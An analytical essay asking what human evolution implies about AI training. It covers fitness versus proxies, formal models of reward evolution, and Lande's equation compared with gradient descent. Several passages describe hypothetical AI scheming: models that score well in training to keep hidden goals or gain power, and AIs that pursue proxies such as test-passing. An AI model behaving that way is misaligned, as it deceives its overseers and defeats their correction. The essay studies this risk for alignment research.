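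Soares supports the modest claim with a thought experiment. Someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build a being that will do everything possible to spread your particular genes. A person who cared only about fitness would welcome the offer, and Soares expects almost everyone else to find it abhorrent. The prospect of death doesn't fully explain the reaction, at least in his own case, since he says he would gladly accept if the being promoted his considered values instead. But that is partly because he would expect it to bring him back.

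Tekofsky replied that some people do maximize fitness, choosing partners for their health and their promise as parents, and turning down careers that would leave no time for a family. She also distrusted thought experiments that involve death or brain surgery, since people have good reason to refuse such offers whatever they value. She proposed a gentler one, in which a genie has found you the perfect partner, but the partner will die if exposed to fine art. She thought the great majority of single people would want to meet this partner, which suggests that they care less about art than they claim. But this is weak evidence that they care about fitness, because they may want the partner for companionship.

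Her best evidence was her own experience. During her first pregnancy she began to feel like part of an organism that stretched across generations, and her own needs felt less important than those of her bloodline. A commenter replied using Hamilton's rule, in which relatedness is one half for a child and one eighth for a cousin. Someone who pursued fitness would therefore have cared about her cousins before she had children, about a quarter as much as she would care about a child, and pregnancy would not have introduced a new kind of concern. She described what sounds like a mother's love for her child, which selection favoured because it raised fitness but which is not a desire for fitness.

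Tekofsky was persuaded and marked her essay "deprecated". She had been using "optimizer" in its everyday sense, in which a student who studies all week but spends one evening with a boyfriend is still optimizing for grades. In this looser sense some people do optimize for descendants, as her examples still show. The disagreement was partly about words, but caring a lot about one's children does differ from constantly looking for new ways to spread one's genes.

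### Does a population of eight billion count as success?

Cannell thinks human evolution should be judged by how many copies of human genes exist, not by people's motives. By that measure, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. He thinks people who complain about condoms are criticising one part of a system without noticing how well the whole works. On his account, people have several overlapping motives that lead to children, including a conscious wish in some people to continue a family line, so it doesn't matter if any one motive fails in many individuals. He would count extinction as a real failure, and he argues that if intelligence usually made species stop breeding, we might have found the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs.

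The missing ruins are weak evidence. Humans are the only species on Earth known to have developed advanced technology, so there is only one case to examine. Cannell also acknowledges that if humans had died out, nobody would be here to discuss it.

A more serious objection is that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals in the same population, not large populations as such. Suppose 100 animals in a population of 1,000 carry gene A. Each carrier leaves 1.05 offspring on average, and every other animal leaves 0.95, because the carriers take some of its food. The next generation contains 105 carriers and 855 others, so the population has fallen to 960 while the carriers' share has risen from 10% to almost 11%. If the harm grows as the gene spreads, the gene can take over while the species declines.

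Trees may have evolved in this way. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit, so the average plant has fewer offspring than the bushes did.

Cannell replies that measuring success by relative frequency also has absurd results. If a gene spread to every member of a species while the population fell from a million to ten, it would be a complete success by that measure. He adds that selection also acts between groups and species, so a gene that ruins its group may eventually disappear with it. His opponent in the comments accepts that this happens but says that selection within species has far more effect. The opponent also objects to picking an extreme result, such as the human population, and calling it the target of the whole process.

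Both measures are open to a further objection. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, tailcalled points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, arguably far more of them than humans, so the target depends on which organisms we count. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* suggests that biologists treat relative fitness as the general target of selection because, in sexual species, selection favors a gene that increases its share of the species' descendants, whether or not the species grows.

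The choice between these measures matters less than it seems, because neither measures what people want. Most human population growth came from falling death rates, as people grew more food and learned to prevent disease. They did so largely because they did not want to be hungry or to watch their children die. Cannell is right that creatures can score well on a measure they don't care about. The corresponding hope for AI is that systems with somewhat different goals from ours could still produce a world that is good for people.

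That hope is less secure if one system gains most of the power. Human motives vary, and people with little interest in children leave room for those with more. Cannell compares a sudden AI takeover to one medieval person seizing the world by magic, and estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still score reasonably well on fitness. He considers even those odds a high risk of disaster.

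### Did selection have a fixed target?

Other critics argue that selection favoured particular traits, which kept changing, rather than one thing called fitness. Pale peppered moths were hard for birds to see on clean English tree trunks. When factory soot blackened the trees, dark moths spread because they were now harder to see, and when the air cleared, pale moths became common again. On this view, fitness is only a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time.

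A breeder can give one version of a gene higher fitness without aiming for fitness. Suppose a gene that affects colour in moths has a pale version and a dark version, and each moth has two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, so 60% of the copies are pale. The breeder likes pale moths and breeds from all of the first group, 36 of the second and 8 of the third. Those 80 parents carry 160 copies, of which 108 are pale, so the pale share in the next generation is about 67.5%. The pale version had higher fitness, but the breeder was selecting for pale moths and didn't need to know what fitness is. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this description. It examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each of them fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.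 It adds that the basic theory of evolution can therefore be stated without mentioning fitness.

If this is right, we should compare people with the traits that selection favoured. Selection favoured ancestors who cared for their children, felt jealous of rivals and enjoyed winning the respect of others, and people still do all of these things. Even computer games offer old pleasures, such as getting better at something or following a good story. On this view, human history is mildly encouraging about training, because the selected traits have lasted through enormous changes in how people live.

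One reply is that the moth breeder, unlike nature, chose a colour first, and fitness followed from that choice. In the wild, dark moths spread when trees were sooty *because* they survived and reproduced better, and pale moths later spread for the same reason. Survival and reproduction explain both changes, so it makes sense to treat them as what selection consistently favoured, even though they required different colours at different times.

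Another reply is that evolution's lack of a fixed target is not reassuring about AI. Curiosity and the fear of death are old, but they did not lead anyone to wipe out smallpox until people understood the disease. An old desire can suddenly produce new behaviour when those who have it learn more or gain new tools. The result was good in the case of smallpox, but a desire that was harmless in an AI's training could become dangerous in the same way. Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything, but says that an AI might find human wishes similarly muddled and feel no obligation to sort them out.

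I would therefore be wrong to treat the persistence of old drives as either a plain success or a plain failure.

People still love their children, but the effect of that love on how many children they have has changed. A developer who rewarded an AI for honest answers would want to know both whether the motives it learned would last and whether they would still lead to honest answers.

### Traits and molecules

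*A lot of people want kids*, from If Anyone Builds It, offers a more practical version of Soares's point that parents would still love a child whose genes had been exchanged for silicon. It imagines a technology that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery, which prevents every illness, lengthens life and leaves the personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would want it for their children.

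A critic can answer that selection acts on inherited differences, whatever material carries them. "Gene" can mean a stretch of a molecule or a unit of inheritance, such as whatever makes pale moths have pale young. If selection favoured organisms simply for having more DNA, we would expect cells to be full of spare copies, which take few resources to make. But human red blood cells discard all their DNA as they mature. So if the new machinery passed on the same traits as the old, replacing the DNA would lose nothing that selection favours.

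This is a good objection to the example as it stands, but the example is easy to fix. Suppose the treatment also meant that the child's own children would inherit none of the family's traits. Many parents would probably still choose it if the alternative was a painful disease. DNA also isn't always just a carrier of useful traits, since some stretches of it, called transposable elements, copy themselves around the genome without helping the organism.

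Wanting humanity to continue, as most people may, does not amount to wanting one's own traits to spread, though the critic may say it does. All humans share most of their inherited traits, and selection within the species depends on the differences. A woman who hopes there will be people in a thousand years need not care whether they have her family's features.

### How the answer depends on the measure

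| Measure | In the past | Today | In the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an individual wants | Food, status, sex, children; nobody knew about genes | Much the same, and very few who learn about genes adopt fitness as their aim | Selection may strengthen the desire for children |
| How many descendants an individual leaves | About two surviving children on average; more for the rich in some societies | Far fewer than many people could raise | Depends on which families grow and whether their children follow them |
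| A gene's share of the population | Some genes spread and others declined | The same | The same |
| The size of the species | Small for most of its history | More than eight billion | The United Nations' 2024 projection peaks at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s |

The premise is about the first row, because a person's aims correspond to an AI's goals. For that row, there is strong evidence that people do not pursue fitness. Cannell's case relies on the last row. The gene's share can't be used to judge humans as a whole, since one version of a gene can only gain a larger share if another version's share shrinks.

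### If selection continues

The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, only two or three generations ago, so selection has had little time to respond. It can respond if the tendency to have children is partly inherited. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf et al., 2015) attributed about 10% of the variation in how many children women have to common genetic variants.

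A standard formula from animal breeding shows what might follow:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$R$ is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. $S$ is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole population. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on.

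If two couples out of ten have no children, two have one, four have two and two have three, the ten couples have 16 children, or 1.6 per couple. But the average *child* comes from a larger family. Two of the children have no siblings, eight come from two-child families and six from three-child families, so the average is 2.25. $S$ is therefore 2.25 − 1.6 = 0.65. If heritability is 0.2, the next generation will average 0.13 more children per couple, or 1.73. Four such increases would take the average above replacement level.

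Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) added the inheritance of family size to population forecasts in *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future*. The United Nations assumed that birth rates in countries with small families would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page's model instead assumes that children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families. Children from large families then make up a growing share of each generation, so birth rates tend to rise and the projected world population is larger than in the United Nations forecast.

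Their result depends on other conditions staying fairly stable. The world average has fallen by about one birth per woman since 1990, far more than a gain of 0.13 per generation would offset. Along with genes, families pass on religion and customs, which children can abandon. Even if selection did bring birth rates back up, it might do so by strengthening people's love of babies or dislike of contraception, without making anyone care about fitness.

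In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines technology staying at its present level while selection acts on humans for a vastly longer time. He describes three kinds of people who might come to dominate. The first would value fitness for its own sake. The second would value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible. The third would have other long-term goals, and would maximize their fitness because a larger share of the population would give those goals more power.

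Carlsmith makes no firm prediction. He thinks people today are closest to the middle case, though their desires for pleasure and status track fitness quite loosely. A wish for as many children as possible doesn't seem far from what many people already want. But he finds it plausible that groups with long-term ideologies would win out, since some of the groups that have come closest to maximizing reproduction have such ideologies. He also warns that the comparison with AI is loose, because selection acts on genomes and not directly on values, and because culture changes much faster than genes.

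Carlsmith describes the present situation as one of *slack*, meaning that selection has left people room to do much worse than they could. On that view, people may fail to pursue fitness partly because conditions changed recently and selection hasn't caught up. More training could likewise remove some of an AI's departures from its objective, either by making the AI value the objective itself or by making it pursue the objective as a means to something else. A birth register would not distinguish a woman who has twelve children because she values her genes from one who has twelve so that her church will one day control the country. He is concerned about AI systems like the second woman, which would score well in training in order to gain power for goals of their own.

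## Why selection produces proxies: formal models and simulations

Economists and computer scientists have modelled when selection favours a creature that wants only descendants over one with proxies, meaning separate desires for things like food, sleep and company. In these models, wanting only descendants works best if the creature understands its world very well, or can plan and learn almost without limit. Otherwise, the creature with proxies leaves more descendants. How much human evolution tells us about AI therefore depends partly on whether AI systems have the same limits.

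### A forager who misjudges her chances

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people enjoy anything other than having successful descendants. They show that wanting only descendants is best for an agent that fully understands the causes and probabilities in its world, but an agent with a poorer understanding does better if it also enjoys some of the things that usually lead to descendants.

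Their model contains one decision. Suppose a forager finds food that is risky to reach. If she eats it, she survives to have children with probability $p$. If she walks on, she survives with probability $q$. She knows neither number and has to rely on her estimates, $\hat p$ and $\hat q$. Surviving to have children is worth 1 to her, and the pleasure of eating is worth $y$. She eats if

$$y + \hat p > \hat q$$

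When $y$ is zero, she eats only because she believes it will help her to have children. Selection can change $y$, since foragers whose taste for food leads to better decisions leave more young. The best value satisfies

$$E[\,p - q \mid \hat p - \hat q = -y\,] = 0$$

The left-hand side is the true advantage of eating, averaged over the occasions when she is exactly undecided. If this average is positive, she refuses food too often, and more pleasure in eating would help. If her estimates are right on average in these cases, the best value of $y$ is zero.

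In one of their examples, the forager's chance of surviving without the food is always 1/3, but her estimate of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Her chance if she eats is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she always judges it correctly. When her two estimates are equal, her true chance with the food averages 1/2, so eating raises her chance of survival by an average of 1/6. More generally, if she thinks eating raises her chance by $t$, the true increase averages $1/6 + t/2$. This is positive whenever $t$ is above $-1/3$, so the best value of $y$ is 1/3.

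Suppose that eating would give her a 50% chance, and she wrongly thinks she has a 70% chance without the food. With no taste for food she walks on, and her chance is only 33%. With the pleasure she eats, because 0.50 + 0.33 is more than 0.70. The pleasure sometimes misleads her too. If eating gives her a 20% chance and she estimates 40% for walking on, she now eats when she should have left the food alone. But on average the pleasure prevents more harm than it causes, as we can see by calculating her chance of survival over all possible occasions:

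| | No pleasure in eating | Pleasure worth 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| She guesses her chance without food | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| She knows her chance without food | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The pleasure that helps an ignorant forager would harm a well-informed one by making it eat every time. So the model explains why selection would produce proxies, but only in creatures that don't understand their situation.

Samuelson and Swinkels think it would have been much harder for selection to give her better beliefs instead. Some people like carrots slightly more than others do, and selection can act on that difference however complicated the effects of carrots are. A brain born knowing about vitamin A and everything it does for a pregnancy would take far more trial and error to produce. People can't easily work this out for themselves either, since nobody has enough pregnancies to discover which nutrients lead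 to healthy babies. The economist Arthur Robson had similarly argued in 2001 that someone rewarded only by descendants would have very few rewards to learn from, whereas rewards for food come every day.

The model explains why the strength of a desire can be a poor guide to how much its object matters for fitness. In the model, pleasure in an action makes up for people's mistakes about what the action leads to, so an action needs no pleasure of its own if people already understand its effects. Someone who enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need to enjoy courtship.

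Fear works similarly. Suppose that each crossing of a swamp full of poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and that a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating one mushroom is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but people who survive the mushroom usually learn to avoid it. People who cross the swamp safely notice nothing that would teach them to stay away, and about 63% of them would be dead after 1,000 crossings. Selection should therefore produce a fear of snakes that is hard to unlearn, whereas people can learn from experience to avoid the mushroom.

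Samuelson and Swinkels do not test their model on data about people. They also assume that selection finds the best strength for each pleasure, which real selection may not do. Their model shows that proxies would have been useful. Simulations can show whether the same is true of creatures that have to learn over a lifetime.

### Searching for the best reward

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated an agent, a simple learning program, on a grid of 36 squares. Walls with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. At the start of each life, the simulation places food in one corner and water in another, where they stay until that life ends. The agent begins with no useful habits and learns from reward which action to take in each situation.

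Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger adds one point to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so it has to keep walking between the food and the water to eat regularly.

The researchers kept this measure of fitness fixed and varied what the agent found rewarding. They tried 3,240 reward functions, gave the agent a lifetime of 75,000 steps with each, and averaged the results over many lives. If rewarding fitness directly were best, the winner would have depended only on hunger. Instead it also depended on thirst:

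| Condition of the agent | Reward per step in the best function |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows matter most. They amount to a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only function penalised thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered a lot. When it was too large, the agent spent so much time drinking that it did not eat often enough.

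The thirst penalty helps because it gives the agent quick feedback. An agent rewarded only for food can begin to learn that drinking is worthwhile only after it has drunk by chance, reached the food and eaten before getting thirsty again. In theory, its learning method would find the best behaviour for that reward given unlimited time. An agent also penalised for thirst learns to drink much sooner, so it has more of its life left for eating.

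Singh and colleagues found something like curiosity in another simulation, where the food was inside two boxes. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. In one version the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain any fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still rewarded opening boxes more than leaving them shut. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for fitness had to start learning then.

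Singh and colleagues found these rewards by trying every combination on a list, so their results show which rewards would be best but not that selection would find them. Other researchers later used simulated evolution in the food-and-water world and found a reward function that did better than the one from the list.

### Do the benefits of proxies disappear with ability?

If a proxy helps because an agent is limited, it should help less as the limits are removed. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this with a simulated bird in a world of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

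The bird plans its route by looking a certain number of steps ahead. If the worm is beyond that range, a reward for worms alone gives the bird no reason to go in any particular direction. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place, which encouraged it to explore. With a moderate planning range, this helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further. But once the bird could look eight steps ahead, far enough to find the worm from anywhere, no other reward did better than the designer's own.

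The researchers then gave the bird almost unlimited planning ability but let it see the worm only when it was on the same square. With a reward for worms alone, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, much worse than moving at random. With the best mixture of rewards, which put nearly all the weight on doing something new, it ate one about every 13 steps. A more sophisticated agent, which could remember where it had already looked, ate one about every 9 steps. Planning ability therefore doesn't remove the need for proxies if the agent lacks information.

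Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit of separate internal rewards shrinks as agents become less limited. This is mildly good news about AI, since future systems will probably plan better and know more than present ones. But developers also give more capable systems harder tasks. A system that could plan a day's work perfectly may still be too limited to manage a year-long project. And even when a proxy no longer helps, training does not select against it unless it does some harm.

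These simulations also differ from AI training in what they vary. Singh and colleagues searched for a reward function, and the agent then learned from it. This search is comparable to selection shaping the reward circuitry in humans. In ordinary AI training, developers choose the reward themselves, so there is usually no outer search for a better one.

Developers can still copy selection's solution on purpose. Suppose a company wants a robot to deliver parcels on time, but the robot learns too slowly. An engineer therefore adds a small reward for keeping its battery full, the equivalent of the thirst penalty. If the robot later sits on its charger while the parcels are late, the cause may be outer misalignment, because the company rewarded it for a full battery. The simulations support the claim that useful rewards can differ from the designer's aim more than the claim that gradient descent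 will produce inner misalignment when the reward matches that aim perfectly.

### When goals themselves evolve

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether simulated creatures could learn if natural selection were the only feedback, with no programmer deciding what they should find rewarding. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One chose its actions and changed with experience. The other rated how good its situation was and guided that learning, so it acted as an inborn set of goals. Creatures that survived and reproduced passed on both networks, with some mutations.

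In Ackley and Littman's simulation, populations that could both learn and evolve survived to the end more often than populations that could do only one. The combination worked because selection could favour a useful goal, such as finding food, and leave each creature to learn how to achieve it. This is early evidence for that two-level arrangement, which humans also have, though the comparison lacked statistical tests.

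One successful population, left to run far past the original time limit, eventually died out. The paper describes an effect called shielding, which can affect whether evolved goals stay accurate. If creatures are born with good habits, a mistake in their goals may do little harm, so selection does little to correct it. The mistake can then spread without much effect until the creatures face a situation their habits don't cover.

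A later simulation found a similar weakness in goals that matter little. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) let agents inherit rewards for eating and for moving. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving, presumably because agents could survive with almost any rewards. Rewards for movement were smaller when food was scarcer or occasionally moved to new places. Rewards for less important foods were also less stable than rewards for normal food. So selection may keep a creature's goals accurate only where mistakes seriously reduce its fitness, which is another reason to expect a mixture of desires that fits fitness well in some places and badly in others.

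### Could selection have produced a desire for fitness?

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the forager knows what success is but misjudges how to achieve it. Human ancestors, by contrast, had no concept of a gene. Some critics conclude that selection could not have made them care about fitness, and that its failure to do so is therefore weak evidence about AI.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that fitness would have been an impractical goal for early humans, partly because pursuing it would have taken so much computation. A child who cared only about fitness would have to work out that stubbing her toe might slightly reduce her chance of having children twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain, because selection favored ancestors who disliked it, only has to work out how to avoid stubbing her toe.

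Their other reason is *description length*, the amount of information needed to specify something. A genome can specify a liking for sweetness briefly, because the tongue already detects sugar and the genome only has to connect that signal to reward. Early humans' senses gave them no evidence that DNA existed, so to make them care about spreading it, the genome would have had to encode a whole model of genes and what affects their spread.

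The length matters because a longer description has more competitors. If we write descriptions as strings of bits (ones and zeros), there are $2^n - 1$ possible descriptions shorter than $n$ bits. A 10-bit goal has at most 1,023 shorter competitors, and a 20-bit goal has at most 1,048,575. Many of these strings would be meaningless, and most of the goals they describe would lead to obviously bad behaviour. But if even one shorter goal works about as well as fitness in the conditions where selection acts, a process that favours short descriptions will tend to find that goal instead.

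Pope and the AI researcher Alex Turner argue for a stronger conclusion, that selection could not have made our ancestors value inclusive genetic fitness. Selection can only act on differences between individuals, and since no ancestor had the concept, none could have valued it even slightly more than her neighbours did. In the breeder's formula $R = h^2 S$, this makes $S$ zero, because the parents of the next generation cannot differ from everyone else in a trait that nobody has. The trait therefore stays at zero however long selection continues.

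Turner explains the same point through learning, arguing that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. If a boy thinks about honey, climbs a tree and gets some, he becomes more likely to think about honey again. He can learn to value fitness this way only if he already has thoughts about fitness for reward to strengthen. His descendants may learn about fitness from Darwin, but too late to affect how selection acted on him.

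This argument is strong. It makes the failure of selection much less surprising, which means a high $q$ in the earlier calculation and therefore weak evidence about trained minds in general. It is also one of several reasons Pope prefers the development comparison. But it explains only why people don't care about fitness under that description.

Ancestors did understand children and grandchildren. A woman could count her grandchildren, see which were healthy and notice that some families grew while others disappeared. A strong desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have matched fitness far better than desires for sweetness and praise do. If the missing concept were the main obstacle, we might expect selection to have strengthened this desire until it dominated all others.

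Selection evidently did not make people want as many grandchildren as possible. One person who raised this objection noticed that he liked the thought of two grandchildren more than none, but found the thought of a hundred worse. He has many feelings that are useful to a parent, such as pleasure in watching a child overcome confusion, but on an ordinary day his desire to read books influences what he does much more. Many people would probably say something similar. Grandchildren are still only a proxy for fitness, since a family could unknowingly raise someone else's baby, but this doesn't explain why people care about so many worse proxies.

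A defender of the missing-concept argument can answer that having a concept is necessary but not sufficient. Some ancestors would also have had to get more grandchildren by planning for them, and their genes would have had to affect how strongly they were inclined to do so. Perhaps people who thought constantly about their grandchildren planned badly and did worse than people who just looked after their children and got on with their neighbours. That would fit the forager model well, since a woman may know what a grandchild is but have very little idea which of today's choices will lead to one.

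This answer is plausible, but it gives up part of the original claim. The defender in that exchange granted that his theory fits the evidence but explains it no better than other theories do, if ancestors had the concept and other obstacles stopped the desire from taking over. We must then ask whether those obstacles also exist in AI training.

Some of these reasons for proxies probably matter less in AI systems. Better planning would make it easier to pursue a distant goal directly, as in Sorg and colleagues' simulation. A genome affects thoughts only through the long process of building a brain, and there may be no gene that makes someone care more about grandchildren without changing much else. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce an AI's thoughts, so it may more easily find a change that affects one goal and little else.

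Another obstacle seems more likely to remain. Selection usually modifies what already exists, and Hubinger and colleagues expect gradient descent to do the same. In their account, a system pursuing a proxy only has to understand how its actions affect the proxy, while a system pursuing the real objective may also have to understand how the proxy affects the objective. This extra understanding is of little use until the system knows how to affect the proxy, so they expect systems to become good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps to acquire the intended goal later. Similarly, human ancestors liked food and disliked pain long before any of them could keep track of how many descendants they had.

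### Language models learn the concepts first

Language models, by contrast, are first trained to predict text, which teaches them a great deal about honesty, kindness, law and what people want before developers start to train them with rewards. If a company then rewards a model for accurate summaries of contracts, the model already has some concept of accuracy. In Turner's terms, it can have thoughts about accuracy, which the reward can strengthen.

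A missing concept therefore can't explain a failure to make a language model care about accuracy, and the fact that the model already has the concept is some reason to expect success. Description length gives another reason. Once a network has learned a concept, training may only have to connect it to the network's choices, as a genome connects the taste of sugar to reward. Suppose this reduces the description of the intended goal from 20 bits to 10. The number of possible shorter rival goals then falls from about a million to about a thousand. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how to measure a network's goals in bits, but they illustrate how much difference prior knowledge could make.

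Unfortunately, the model also learns about rival goals from the same text. It learns what an accurate summary is and what a tired paralegal is likely to accept as accurate. If paralegals decide the reward, the second concept may predict it better. The model has both concepts from the start, much as our ancestors knew about both grandchildren and honey, but having a concept of the intended goal does not guarantee that this goal will come to dominate. Hubinger and colleagues suggest looking for training cases in which the intended goal and a rival call for different behaviour. The company could include contracts with errors that paralegals usually miss, and have specialists check the summaries. One well-chosen case can count against many rivals at once, but a more complicated intended goal has more rivals to rule out.

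Long tasks bring back the forager's problem. A model writing software that a hospital will use for years may understand that the hospital wants reliable software, yet be unable to tell which of today's decisions will make it reliable. If training rewards the model at the end of each day for passing tests, a direct liking for passing tests could earn more reward than trying to reason about the next ten years. Having learned the concept of reliability from text doesn't solve this, because the difficulty is in predicting consequences.

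The different order also weakens Soares's point that people who understand evolution still don't pursue fitness. People learned about natural selection only after it had shaped their desires, and it has had only a few generations to act on how they respond to the idea. A language model can understand its training objective while many thousands of updates to its weights are still to come, so training can reward it for acting on that understanding, which selection could not do with early humans.

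Hubinger and colleagues warn that this could have two results. Training might build the objective into the model's own goals, or the model might learn the objective only as a fact, as a student learns what an examiner likes, and keep a different goal. If that goal also concerns what happens after training, and the model predicts that the corrections will eventually stop, it has a reason to score well until then so that training does not change its goal. Early humans could not have done this, because they did not know that selection was acting on them.

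## How far gradient descent resembles natural selection

The argument from evolution depends on its third premise, that AI training resembles natural selection in the ways that led humans not to have fitness as their goal. Both processes make small changes that tend to improve a score, and the equations that describe them look very similar. They differ more in what they change and in how much information each change is based on.

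### Two equations

In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for the effect of selection on several traits at once. It extends the breeder's formula $R = h^2 S$ to traits that depend on some of the same genes:

$$\Delta \bar z = G \, \nabla \ln \bar W$$

The gradient descent update, written this time for all the weights together, is

$$\Delta \theta = -\eta \, \nabla L$$

In both equations, $\Delta$ is the change in one step, which is one generation of animals or one update of a network. The list of the population's average traits, such as leg length and ear length, is $\bar z$, and the list of the network's weights is $\theta$. Average fitness is $\bar W$, the natural logarithm is $\ln$, and the loss is $L$. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for a list of slopes, which show how fast $\ln \bar W$ rises with each average trait, or $L$ with each weight. The minus sign is there because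 training lowers the loss, while selection raises fitness.

$G$ plays a similar role to the learning rate $\eta$, but it is a matrix rather than a single number. Its diagonal entries measure the population's heritable variation in each trait. Its other entries measure how much the genes that raise one trait also tend to raise another.

Suppose that longer legs help wolves to survive and that the length of their ears makes no difference. The slopes are 0.1 for legs and 0 for ears. If $G$ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, the change in one generation is

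$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

The wolves' ears grow half as fast as their legs, although long ears don't benefit them. Someone who looked only at the result might waste a lot of time trying to work out the purpose of long ears.

In gradient descent, a weight with a slope of zero does not move, so training might seem to have no such side effects. But weights are not traits. Many of a network's behaviours depend on the same weights, and an update that improves one behaviour can alter another. If $f$ is a list of measurable behaviours, a small update changes them by approximately

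$$\Delta f = -\eta \, K \, \nabla_f L$$

Here $\nabla_f L$ lists how fast the loss rises with each behaviour, and $K$, which takes the place of $G$, shows how far each pair of behaviours depends on the same weights. Suppose a chatbot's training rewards helpfulness and ignores flattery, and $K$ has the same entries as the wolves' table. With a learning rate of 1 and a slope of −0.1 for helpfulness, helpfulness rises by 0.1 and flattery by 0.05. The numbers are invented, but the formula follows from the ordinary gradient descent update, so both processes can produce unselected changes.

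Lande's equation assumes that an organism's fitness does not depend on how common each trait is. Trees competing for light break this assumption, because a tall trunk is less of an advantage once every neighbour has one. A loss function on a fixed collection of text does not shift in this way as the model learns. Some AI training does have a shifting target, as when a system learns a game by playing against copies of itself and the success of a strategy depends on how the copies play.

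### When selection amounts to gradient descent

Under stricter assumptions, selection follows the slope of fitness on average, even though no organism measures that slope. In a simple case, an organism splits into an exact copy and a slightly mutated one. Only one of the two survives to split again, and the fitter is more likely to. If genomes are drawn as points on a map, we can let fitness rise towards the east and stay the same from north to south. Say 100 mutations of equal size point in each of the four directions, and 60 of the eastward ones survive, 40 of the westward ones, and 50 each of the northward and southward ones. The northward and southward steps cancel out, so the net movement is 20 steps east, which is uphill, though chance makes the movement noisy.

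The proof of this result needs six conditions:

1. Each genome has a fixed fitness score, whatever other organisms are doing.
2. A genome is a list of continuous numbers, and the list never gets longer or shorter.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. The population is only one or two organisms.
6. Organisms never mix their genes.

No real species meets all six conditions. A second version of the argument drops the last two and allows a large population that mixes its genes, as long as the mixing eventually reaches everyone. No new species can then split off, and each mutation either spreads to the whole population or disappears.

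The main objection is that these conditions leave out what matters. The randomness is also of the wrong kind. In ordinary training, it comes from which examples happen to be in a batch. If two weights both respond to pictures of snow, a batch with a lot of snow moves them together. In the simplified model of selection, mutations that don't affect fitness have no such pattern. The critic adds that the result was inevitable. If a process tries small steps equally in all directions and responds only to whether the score improved, only the slope could give it a direction, so almost any method of trial and error would give the same result.

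A defender of the result can reply that animals also meet their environments in batches, so one hard winter affects many traits together. The defender can add that engineers use many variants of gradient descent, with different noise and step sizes, and that nobody expects the argument about goals to depend on which one a company picks. A critic can answer that the choice does matter, because variants that reach a similar loss can produce networks with different characteristics.

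For the argument about AI, the proof's biggest omission is learning within a lifetime. In the proof, selection scores the genome, and the genome itself acts, without a brain that learns. The result therefore supports the claim that gradient descent and natural selection both reinforce whatever small changes help now. But because human desires come from brains that learn, the result gives no reason to expect a network's goals to be as loosely related to its loss as human desires are to fitness.

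### Training language models by mutation

Engineers can now compare the two processes on the same network. In an *evolution strategy*, a program makes many copies of a network, adds a little random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original network towards the noise in copies that did well and away from the noise in copies that did badly:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i \, \varepsilon_i$$

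Here $N$ is the number of copies, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $Z_i$ is that copy's score relative to the average, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The method never computes a gradient. Yet *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves for a broad class of objectives that the expected update approaches the gradient as networks grow, if the noise shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of weights. With more noise than that, the two can still differ in large networks.

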